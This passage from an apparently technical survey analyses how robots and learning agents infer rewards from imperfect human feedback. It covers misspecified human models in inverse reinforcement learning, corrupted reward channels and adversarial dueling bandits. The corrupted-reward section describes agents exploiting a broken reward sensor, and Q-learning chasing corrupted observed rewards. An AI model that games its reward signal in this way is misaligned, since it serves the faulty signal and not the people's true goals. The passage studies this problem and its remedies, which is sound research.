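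Shah and colleagues tested the three kinds of feedback on a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs of 150 episodes for each algorithm. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three. TAMER struggled with advantage feedback and failed with reward feedback, which is inevitable if it looks only one move ahead. Q-learning succeeded with policy feedback here but failed with it in the earlier simulations. A lower discount factor or a different treatment of the goal could explain the difference, and either would be consistent with the arithmetic above. Q-learning's success with advantage feedback is not guaranteed by any proof, because the feedback changes whenever the policy does. MacGlashan and colleagues had found Q-learning unreliable with this feedback, with 14% of runs still doing badly after 100 episodes.

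### Ratings that drift

More recent work still uses live trainers but relies less on their scores. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how the bias towards praise in TAMER training relates to the robot's appearance. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses trainers whose standards shift during a session, so that the same driving might earn a 7 in the first minute and a 5 in the tenth. The earlier GUIDE system fitted a model to people's running scores so that training could continue after the person had left. Such a model would treat the 7 and the 5 as a difference in driving quality.

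*Pref-GUIDE* converts the scores into comparisons between moments close together in time. If a trainer's standard hardly changes within such a window, it affects both scores equally and cancels out, much as a constant bonus does in COACH. The method still requires the trainer to judge both moments by the same rule, and a trainer who praises improvement does not quite do that. The second of two equally good moves may score lower because it does not improve on the first.

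## How wrong can an inferred reward be when the model of the person is slightly wrong?

When trainers use praise as a hint or as encouragement, the feedback model has the wrong form. Often the mismatch is milder. The model has the right form, but one of its numbers is off, or the person follows it closely but not exactly. Two research groups have proved theorems about how far the inferred reward can then be from the true one. One group found that, under conditions it considers reasonable, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward, while the other found that a small error in the model can make the reward almost arbitrarily bad. The results are compatible because the groups measure errors differently and allow different sets of possible rewards.

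### A wrong rationality constant

Suppose a person accepts an offer worth r with probability σ(βr), where σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model and β the rationality constant. If r = 1 and β = 1, the person accepts 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 2 looks for the reward that would produce this frequency at β = 2, and finds 0.5. In general,

$$\hat r = \frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}}\; r$$

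The robot still ranks the options correctly, as it did with the decisive trainer who nearly always picked the short corridor, but it may misjudge whether an option is worth a known cost. Suppose the delivery robot can do the person a favour worth 1, using electricity that costs 0.6 in the same units. The favour is worth doing, with a gain of 0.4, but a robot that has inferred a benefit of 0.5 declines. If it had assumed β = 0.5 instead, it would have inferred a benefit of 2 and accepted a cost of up to twice what the favour is worth.

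The same thing happens in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where the trainer performs the task and the learner infers a reward from the demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a demonstrator who is more or less random than assumed behaves just like one who has the assumed randomness but a rescaled reward. If the learner infers the whole reward this way, including costs, every part is scaled by the same factor and the learner's decisions stay the same. The robot in the example went wrong because it compared an inferred benefit with a cost it got from another source.

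### A tiny bias that ruins the estimate

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether the KL divergence between a person's real behaviour and the assumed model limits the error in the inferred reward. In their setting, parameters θ determine the reward, and the learner estimates θ from demonstrations by maximum likelihood. The true parameters are θ* and the estimate is θ̃.

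Their negative result uses a strict measure of how good the feedback model is. The KL divergence has to stay below some ε in every state and for every possible reward. Even then, for any problem with continuous actions, any feedback model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who meets this requirement and for whom

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sup_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$$

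The right-hand side is half the squared diameter of the parameter space, however small ε is. (The constant seems slightly too large. If the estimate falls in the middle of an interval, no parameter is further away than half the diameter, and the square of that is a quarter. The conclusion is hardly less bleak with a quarter.)

The proof constructs this human after the demonstrations have been collected. It starts with the learner's estimate θ̃, a reward θ* far from it, and an interval of small width δ around each demonstrated action. If the true reward is θ*, the human follows the assumed model except inside these intervals, where the probability density rises to the model's maximum. For every other reward, the human follows the model exactly. The demonstrated actions are now the most likely ones under θ*, so a learner that knew about this deviation would choose θ*. But the n intervals have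 a total width of at most nδ, so a small enough δ brings the KL divergence below any ε.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person makes a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. The person prefers high numbers when θ is near 1 and low numbers when θ is near 0. The learner sees the person choose 1 and concludes that θ is about 1. The person's θ is actually close to 0, but the probability density of their choices in a tiny interval around 1 is a billion times what the model predicts. If the interval is 10<sup>−12</sup> wide, the KL divergence between the person's actual choice distribution and the model's is only about 0.006, yet the estimate of θ is off by nearly the whole range.

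Such a person would land in the interval about three times in 10,000 choices. The observed choice is therefore very unrepresentative, even though it is the single most likely point. Given thousands of choices by the same person, the learner would see mostly ordinary low-number behaviour, and its estimate would move close to 0. The theorem's construction avoids this by fitting the quirk to whatever demonstrations exist, with narrower intervals when there are more of them. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it is unlikely to occur in practice.

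### When a small modelling error does stay small

Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values, the log-probability of each action has to curve downwards at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. The likelihood then has a single peak that is nowhere flat. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(\text{real behaviour in } s \,\|\, \text{assumed behaviour in } s\bigr)\Bigr]$$

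where the average on the right runs over the states the person actually visits, with the true reward. If c = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. The bound is linear in the squared error, so to halve the error itself one needs a model with a quarter of the divergence.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing how well θ̃ and θ* fit the person's behaviour under the assumed model. The inferred parameters θ̃ fit best, but their average log-likelihood can exceed that of θ* by at most the KL divergence at θ*, because no model predicts the person better than the person's own probabilities. By strong log-concavity, if θ* is at distance d from θ̃, its average log-likelihood is lower by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 is at most the KL divergence. With limited data there is also sampling error, which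 the theorem leaves out by assuming that the true parameters best fit the demonstrations under the person's real policy.

The bound can be tested on a model with the wrong β, in which the person accepts with probability σ(2r) when the real probability is σ(r). If the true r is 1, the KL divergence is 0.083. If rewards can lie between 0 and 2, the smallest curvature is about 0.07, and the bound allows a squared error of 2.3, while the actual squared error is 0.25. On a wider range the bound soon becomes useless, because the logistic curve flattens out. At r = 10 its curvature is about 0.00005, and even a divergence of 0.01 would allow a squared error above 400.

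Log-concavity can also fail outright. In Hong and colleagues' ice cream example, the condition means that once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate never makes them switch back. But in their 3 × 3 navigation grid, going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, and not when it is between 4 and 6. When a learner sees the person go up, the likelihood of θ therefore has two separate peaks, and a slight error in the model of the person can change which one is higher.

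### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested whether natural biases behave more like the good case or the bad one. In three 8 × 4 gridworlds, an agent could cross terrain with lava to reach a distant goal worth θ = 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner inferred θ by assuming that the demonstrator was noisily optimal. Some demonstrators instead underestimated the risk of slipping and so favoured the goal too much, while others were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. In all three gridworlds, the reward error grew with the KL divergence and was small when the divergence was small.

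They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from demonstrators who misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game. For the test with human data, ten people played a simplified version, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then started with a feedback model of near-optimal play and mixed in more and more of the imitated human policy. The reward error fell without sudden jumps as the model came closer to the human policy.

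This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, on a limited range, and the biases varied smoothly. The theory alone would not have predicted such good results either. For a short-sighted demonstrator, Hong and colleagues prove that the average KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R<sub>max</sub> the largest reward, γ̃ the assumed discount factor and γ* the person's own. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this allows a divergence of 500. A model that predicted a uniformly random choice among the five actions would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

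### Models that tolerate no small error

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which deviations from the assumed behavior still leave the learner with a reward as good as the true one. They assume unlimited data, so the learner knows the person's policy exactly, and they let the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state.

How much error in the model is acceptable depends on what the inferred reward must get right. The Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This condition allows many kinds of noise, but not a short-sighted person who usually stops at the waypoint. The Boltzmann model gives the right ordering of all policies only if it is wrong about nothing except β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no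 deviation from it, even when only the optimal policies need to be right.

Skalse and Abate (2023) also found that the learner must have exactly the right discount factor and dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states). This result concerned exact recovery, and they presumed that nearly correct values would give nearly correct policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined this with a measure of distance between rewards and found that no such guarantee exists.

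The measure, called STARC, ignores changes to a reward that cannot affect how it orders policies. One such change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, for any function Φ. Another shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. To compare two rewards, STARC removes both kinds of change from each, rescales what remains to length 1 and halves the distance between the results. Two rewards that order all policies identically have distance 0, two that order them oppositely have distance 1, and unrelated ones are near 0.5. A small STARC distance limits the true value lost by optimising the wrong reward, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same.

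Using this measure, they showed that the reward inferred with the Boltzmann model is always within ε of the true one if and only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own. A wrong β satisfies this condition with ε = 0, but real biases may not satisfy it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes nearly the same condition, but uses ordinary distance between reward parameters. It concludes that, apart from estimation error, the learned reward transfers to new settings as well as the expert does.

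A small error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Suppose a robot can go to its dock directly or through the mail room. Take any reward function, add 900 for entering the mail room and subtract 1,000 for moving from there to the dock. A person with a discount factor of 0.90 demonstrates the same behaviour under both rewards, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. But the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and plans with it, which makes the mail-room route worse by 10 under the new reward. If that route was better by 5 under the original reward, it is worse by 5 under the new one. The demonstrations are identical, so the learner infers the same reward in both cases and must be wrong in one. Larger bonuses and penalties make the discrepancy as large as one likes, even if the discount factors are 0.900 and 0.901.

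Skalse and Abate prove that this is possible in every environment where actions make a difference, and that the resulting STARC distance can reach 0.5, about as far off as an unrelated reward. Nobody knows a person's discount factor to three decimal places, and a single discount factor may not be the right form. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that extensive behavioural research suggests people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls over time.

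A wrong model of the dynamics causes the same problem. In one example, an agent moves on a grid that wraps around at the edges. On a slippery floor, the action "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse these signs for leftward moves, so a person on the slippery floor behaves identically under either one. On a floor with good grip, the first reward makes the agent go right and the second makes it go left.

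The most general result in the 2024 paper is that no continuous feedback model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a STARC distance below 1 when the person's real policy may differ slightly from the predicted one. The guarantee fails for weak preferences. Someone who cares very little about a task acts almost randomly, and so does someone with equally weak but exactly opposite preferences. Their behaviour differs only slightly, but their rewards order all policies oppositely. Requiring a minimum reward size does not help, because nearly all of that size can come from potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

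### Why the two verdicts differ

The two groups disagree most visibly about the discount factor. Hong and colleagues conclude that a small error in it leads to a bounded error in the reward, while Skalse and Abate conclude that it can lead to almost any reward. Their results differ because they allow different sets of rewards. In the gridworlds, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the learner could not infer a reward of 900 for one move and −1,000 for the next. If the learner may consider every reward function, some changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, leave the predicted behaviour the same. These changes do not affect the likelihood, so c cannot be above zero and the bound of Hong and colleagues does not apply.

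For small deviations in the policy, the choice of distance between rewards also matters. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between parameters, which treats confusing two very weak, opposite preferences as a small error, whereas STARC puts them as far apart as possible. Conversely, if a wrong β rescales the whole reward, so that the algorithm infers 0.5 in place of 1, the parameter is wrong but the STARC distance is zero. The scale matters if a robot has to weigh an inferred benefit against a known penalty, but a robot that infers the whole reward and then optimises it needs only the ordering.

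Skalse and Abate object that the other group's condition, strong log-concavity, is opaque and largely unexamined, and that in most real cases no single reward fits best. But their own theorems describe the worst case, and they acknowledge that one pair of awkward rewards is enough to make a model count as non-robust. A learner that prefers simple rewards might never propose such a pair. To avoid this problem, they suggest restricting the set of rewards, provided the set still contains the true one.

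For a robot with a few unknown weights on known features, the bound of Hong and colleagues is the better guide, provided someone checks the curvature. A reward model that can assign any value to any move does have flat directions, and only the learner's bias toward some rewards over others keeps it away from bad rewards. In both cases, a good fit in one environment does not ensure good behaviour in another. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the parameters rather than in performance because, they note, a new environment can amplify even a small reward error.

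Recent positive results also depend on ruling out the flat directions or on having enough curvature. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the reward by the errors in the estimated action values and in the estimated log-probabilities of the person's actions. It fixes a reference point for the values and measures reward error in an ordinary squared norm. The bound multiplies the log-probability errors by 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.98, and by further factors that depend on how well the demonstrations cover the relevant states.

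*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learning from comparisons when the learner cannot see the full state and must use beliefs about it, computed from an imperfect model of the environment. With suitable tuning, the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the error in the beliefs, so halving the bias requires cutting that error to a quarter. The proof relies on strong convexity, which plays the same role as strong log-concavity does for Hong and colleagues.

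### Options the person never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the learner is wrong about which options the person was choosing from, a risk Jeon and colleagues had pointed out. The paper opens with a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

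They sorted these errors by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the robot's assumed set of options relates to the real one. For each class, they simulated 24 cases in gridworlds with lava. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knows the real set, so it can be negative.

| Best option available to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
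|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of these errors did not change the robot's behaviour. The mean of 2.059 comes largely from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real set and the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret if the person would pick the same option from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both orders are equally likely.

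Severe errors happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes. Suppose a person can take a route across five squares of lava or one across six, and picks five. The robot wrongly assumes that the options were one, three and five squares. Using the Boltzmann model with β = 1, it compares two hypotheses, that each square of lava is worth −1 or +1 to the person. With the real options, the choice favours the true value, −1, by 2.7 to 1. With the assumed options, it favours +1 by 55 to 1, and a second such demonstration raises this to about 3,000 to 1.

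Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large assumed set, since this makes the last row of the table less likely. In the lava example, this helps only a little. If the robot adds the six-square route to its options, the odds for the wrong conclusion fall from 55 to 16. The peanut robot's set was already too large. In their one experiment with a realistic bias, the assumed set was also too large. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked a route that stayed clear of the lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected that route, so it inferred a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666.

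### When the learner knows the bias

Overlooking options is one of many biases, and correcting for them takes effort. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much that correction improves the inferred reward. They simulated their demonstrators because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so there would be nothing to compare the estimate with. They modeled each bias as a change to the equation a rational agent uses to compute values. For example, short-sighted agents discounted the future too heavily, and optimistic ones exaggerated the probability of good outcomes.

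The first tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards each. The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that gives all 64 rewards equal probability, regardless of the demonstrations, scores log 64, or about 4.16.

When the learner mistook a systematically biased demonstrator for a noisily rational one, it could score worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. The score was log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a learner with a wrong model becomes more confident as it sees more demonstrations. Hong and colleagues saw nothing this severe, but they scored a single best estimate of one number, so their score did not penalise misplaced confidence.

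When the learner knew the bias, it often did better with a biased demonstrator than with a perfectly rational one. With enough data, this held at least at some strengths for every bias tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses. Bias can help because a rational person behaves the same way under many different rewards. In one example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals the preference. Random noise in a person's choices helps for the same reason. If someone always takes the shorter corridor, the learner can infer only that it is better. If they sometimes take the longer one, the learner can also infer how much better the shorter one is from how often they take it, provided it knows β, which sets how noisy their choices are.

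Chan and colleagues also found some evidence that the learner can do better than with the noisily rational model if it assumes the right type of bias, even with only a rough estimate of the bias's strength. This is a more realistic target than an exact model, but someone has to specify the type of bias, because impossibility results apply to a learner that tries to infer both the bias and the reward from the same behaviour.

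## What can be guaranteed when the feedback is completely arbitrary?

Every result so far depends on some link between the trainer's goal and the feedback, such as a consistency p or a small divergence from a known model. Without one, no algorithm can be guaranteed to perform well on the trainer's goal. The proof is a few lines long and applies to every kind of feedback. An algorithm can still be guaranteed to perform well as measured by the feedback itself.

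### Two worlds with the same feedback

Suppose the delivery robot makes T trips to its dock. In world A, each trip by the short corridor is worth 1 to the trainer and each trip by the long one 0. In world B, these values are reversed. The trainer gives the same feedback in both worlds, for example "right" after every short trip and "wrong" after every long one.

The robot's choices depend only on this feedback and any coin tosses of its own, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. Let N be the expected number of long trips. The robot's regret is N in world A and T − N in world B. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

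A robot that ignores the trainer and tosses a coin before every trip has an expected regret of exactly T/2 in both worlds, and no algorithm has a better worst case. More data does not help, because in one of the worlds the average regret per trip stays at 1/2 or above however large T becomes.

The proof applies to scores, comparisons and corrections as well as labels, as long as the same feedback can occur in both worlds. An assumption about the trainer therefore helps only if it rules that out. If each label is correct with probability 0.9, a trainer who says "right" after 90% of short trips can exist only in world A, so the robot can tell which world it is in. A trustworthy reward from the environment would also let the robot tell the worlds apart.

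### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version for agents that move through many states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A corruption function C<sub>s</sub> turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. Everitt and colleagues measure regret in true reward.

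The theorem needs a rich class of possible environments. Rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function that can be built from them. Then every policy π satisfies

$$\text{worst-case regret of } \pi \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'}\ \bigl(\text{worst-case regret of } \pi'\bigr)$$

so even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst one.

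The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s). The mirror image's corruption function first undoes this flip and then applies the original corruption, so the agent observes the same rewards and acts the same way in both environments. If it collects a true total of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The highest total in the mirror image is t − m, so the agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

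Everitt and colleagues summarise their result as "no agent can outperform a random one", which is slightly more than they proved. Suppose nine of a robot's ten possible moves lead to the kitchen and one leads to the hall. If only the hall is worth anything, a robot that picks moves at random loses 90% of the available reward. A robot that divides its time equally between the two rooms never loses more than half.

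The class of possible rewards can also be much smaller. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) measures regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst attainable values. If the agent cannot learn about the true reward, and the possible rewards include just one reward function and its negative, every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in the worst case.

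Turner also examined what happens if a supervisor can later replace the agent's policy with the right one. Suppose the replacement comes after t steps, and the agent has stayed where it can return to its starting point within k steps. In the worst case, the agent then loses at most a share 1 − γ<sup>t+k</sup> of the value. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, this is 14%. The bound no longer holds if the agent has to make an irreversible choice before the supervisor steps in. It also requires a supervisor who knows the goal and can install any policy, which Turner calls unrealistic.

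### Why it is not enough to limit the number of corrupt states

Everitt and colleagues next made the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, that high true rewards are common, and that at most two states have corrupt rewards. They still constructed a class of such environments in which two idealised agents do almost as badly as possible. One agent maximises the observed reward, and the other uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the observed one. With n states that might be corrupt, both have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 when n is ten.

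The Bayesian agent explores and then settles in the state that seems best given its observations and prior beliefs. But the class contains another environment with the same observed rewards, in which this state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. This requires only two corrupt states, and the agent cannot find out which states they are.

The limit does not help because it restricts only the number of corrupt states, and a corrupt state gives a false reward on every visit. The corruption budget C would therefore have to grow in proportion to T, making the earlier bound of 2C on the extra regret useless.

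A quantilising agent gets some protection from corrupt rewards by visiting every state and then picking one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If only 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06. In a small gridworld with one corrupt tile and four good ones, Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of only 0.01. Quantilising agents averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, because a random pick was less likely to land on a good tile.

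### Checking a state from somewhere else

Learning becomes possible again if the agent can check its rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues let the agent observe the rewards of other states too, and call this decoupled feedback. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is good.

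They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. Some states may be known to be safe, and at most q of the others give false information. The agent can then learn every true reward if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe its reward from a safe state.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

In the second case, the agent can learn the true rewards by majority vote. With q = 2 and five places to ask from, at most two answers are wrong, so at least three are correct. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary learning problem, and its average regret goes to zero.

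The theorem shows that learning is possible in finite expected time, but that time may be very long. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has asked about every state from every place. For 25 states, four actions and an expected travel time of at most four steps between any two states, the bound is about 16 billion steps.

This remedy requires trainers to judge situations that the robot is not in, from a description or from memory. Someone also has to know a place where their judgements are reliable, or a limit on how many places produce false judgements. Most importantly, the errors have to be caused by the place where the robot asks. If the trainer favours the long corridor because the camera covers it better, the robot will get the same wrong answer wherever it asks, and a majority vote will not correct it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that systematic human errors probably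 need different assumptions, and that an agent cannot distinguish honest reports from reports that are all false in a consistent way.

They think occasional careful evaluations, given while the agent is back in the laboratory, could meet the conditions. So could stories about human values, because there are many places where an agent can hear stories about any situation. Inferring the goal from a person's actions is a borderline case, since those actions mostly provide information about nearby states. They constructed a two-state example in which an agent misperceives the person's action in one state and stays there forever.

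### Doing well by the feedback

The two-world proof no longer works if the benchmark is the feedback itself, because the feedback is the same in both worlds.

When the feedback can change from round to round, the usual benchmark is the best single option in hindsight. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) studied this problem in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, with K options and T rounds. Before the first round, an adversary chooses a table for every round that gives the probability P<sub>t</sub>(i, j) that option i beats option j. The only constraint is that P<sub>t</sub>(i, j) and P<sub>t</sub>(j, i) add up to 1, so the preferences can contain cycles and can be unrelated from one round to the next.

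To define the best option, much earlier work assumed a Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other one head to head. Such an option may not exist, and requiring the same one in every round would force the adversary to be consistent. Saha and colleagues instead use the Borda score, which is the probability of winning against a randomly chosen other option:

$$b_t(i) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P_t(i,j)$$

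The Borda winner is the option with the highest total score over all rounds, and there is always at least one. Suppose the trainer compares three routes and has the same preferences in every round:

| Route | Against short | Against long | Against mail room | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Long corridor | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Through the mail room | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.50 |

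There is no Condorcet winner, because the short corridor usually beats the long one, the long one usually beats the mail room, and the mail room usually beats the short corridor. The short corridor is the Borda winner because it beats the long one by a large margin. If the long corridor closed, the mail room would win. So the Borda winner depends on which other options are available, even when the trainer's opinion of the remaining ones stays the same.

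The regret of a round is the winner's score minus the average score of the two options the learner compared. Comparing the long corridor with the mail room gives a regret of 0.65 − 0.425 = 0.225. Comparing the short corridor with itself gives zero regret but provides no information.

The algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, gives each option a probability, initially 1/K, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw two options x and y independently using the current probabilities q. They may be the same option.
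2. Observe which one wins.
3. If x wins, credit it with 1/(K·q(x)·q(y)). Credit every other option with zero, and if x loses, credit x with zero as well.
4. Give each option a weight that grows exponentially with its total credit, and turn the weights into probabilities.
5. Mix in a small share γ of uniformly random choice, so that every option keeps a probability of at least γ/K.

Dividing by the probabilities compensates for pairs the learner rarely sees. In the first round of the example, a win earns a credit of 1/(3 × 1/9) = 3. The short corridor is drawn first a third of the time and then wins 60% of the time on average, counting a comparison with itself as a 50% chance. Its expected credit is 3 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.6. This is the Borda score shifted slightly, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. The estimate needs no assumption about earlier or later rounds, so it stays correct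 on average when the preferences change.

With suitable settings, the expected regret is at most

$$6\,(K\log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

For three routes, this allows an average regret of 0.09 per round after a million rounds. Halving that average takes eight times as many rounds. Algorithms that observe numerical scores directly can reach regret of order √T, so they need only four times as many.

Saha and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the order K<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>. In their hard case, half the options are good and half are bad. Good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one good option that beats them with probability 0.9 + ε. Two options from the same half are evenly matched, so the learner can find the best option only by comparing good options with bad ones. It needs on the order of K/ε² such comparisons and loses about 0.2 on each. If it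 chooses another good option instead, it loses an amount proportional to ε in every round. When ε is about (K/T)<sup>1/3</sup>, the total loss is on the order of K<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup> either way.

The slow rate comes from the Borda benchmark, which can require the learner to try options it already knows are poor. The rate would stay slow even with a perfectly steady trainer, because the preferences in this hard case never change.

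### What a more consistent adversary changes

Regret grows much more slowly, with only the logarithm of T, if one option's average Borda score so far is at least Δ higher than any other option's after every round. The learner can then compare random pairs until the confidence interval for one option lies entirely above all the others, and choose that option from then on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's regret is at most 64(K/Δ²) log(2KT/δ). Saha and colleagues proved that the factor K/Δ² is unavoidable.

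The constants are large, however. With three routes, a lead of 0.15 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 159,000 after a million rounds, while the general bound is about 89,000. After a billion rounds, this bound is about 218,000 and the general bound is about 8.9 million.

A fixed Condorcet winner, meaning one option that beats all others in every round, also helps. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) gave an algorithm whose regret in this case is of order √(KT), even when the winning margins change adversarially. They measured regret by those margins instead of by Borda scores. Their bound on Borda regret against an adversary still grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>. They also cite a web-search dataset that has no Condorcet winner.

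The T<sup>2/3</sup> rate also holds in related settings. Gajane (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, found it for learners that show more than two options at once and see only which one is the favourite. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, studied cases where the pair shown also affects what happens next, as when a recommendation changes what a user wants to see later. If each episode has H steps, this effect increases the unavoidable regret by a factor of H<sup>1/3</sup>.

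In all these results, low regret means agreement with the trainer, who may be hostile. Suppose a saboteur wants the robot to waste time and prefers the long corridor in 90% of comparisons. The long corridor is then the Borda winner, and an algorithm with low regret will learn to take it. The faster rates make this worse, because a consistent saboteur gives the long corridor the fixed lead that lets the learner settle early.

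The adversary must also choose all the tables in advance, so the feedback is not completely arbitrary. A trainer who reacts to the learner's progress, as the people who trained the virtual dog did, does not meet this condition.

### Robots that learn from any kind of correction

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) applies the same idea to robotics but adds a link to the trainer's goal. The aim was a single algorithm that could learn from demonstrations, comparisons and spoken hints such as "avoid doors". The designer converts each piece of feedback into a pseudo-loss, which assigns a penalty to every action the robot could have taken. For example, if the trainer points out a better action, that action gets a penalty of 0 and all others get 100. The robot then uses a standard online learning algorithm to keep the total penalty low.

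For suitable (convex) penalties, such algorithms have regret of order √T against the best fixed policy, whatever the sequence of penalties. This is again a guarantee about the feedback. To get one about the trainer's true cost c<sub>t</sub>, Schmittle and colleagues assume that in every round

$$\ell_t(a_t)-\ell_t(\hat a_t)\;\ge\; c_t(a_t)-c_t(\hat a_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\bigl(c_t(a_t)-c_t(a_t^*)\bigr)$$

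where ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the pseudo-loss, a<sub>t</sub> the robot's action, â<sub>t</sub> the action with the lowest pseudo-loss, and a*<sub>t</sub> the action the trainer would truly like best. The designer can satisfy the left-hand inequality by making the penalties large enough, although larger penalties also weaken the final bound. The right-hand inequality depends on the trainer. It is the condition that Shivaswamy and Joachims use for corrections, without their slack.

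The guarantee also requires that some policy available to the robot have a total penalty of at most order √T. The regret against the trainer's true cost is then at most of order √T/α. This assumption excludes much of what an adversary could do. If the trainer alternates between demanding left and right in the same situation, every policy collects penalties at a steady rate, and the bound grows in proportion to T.

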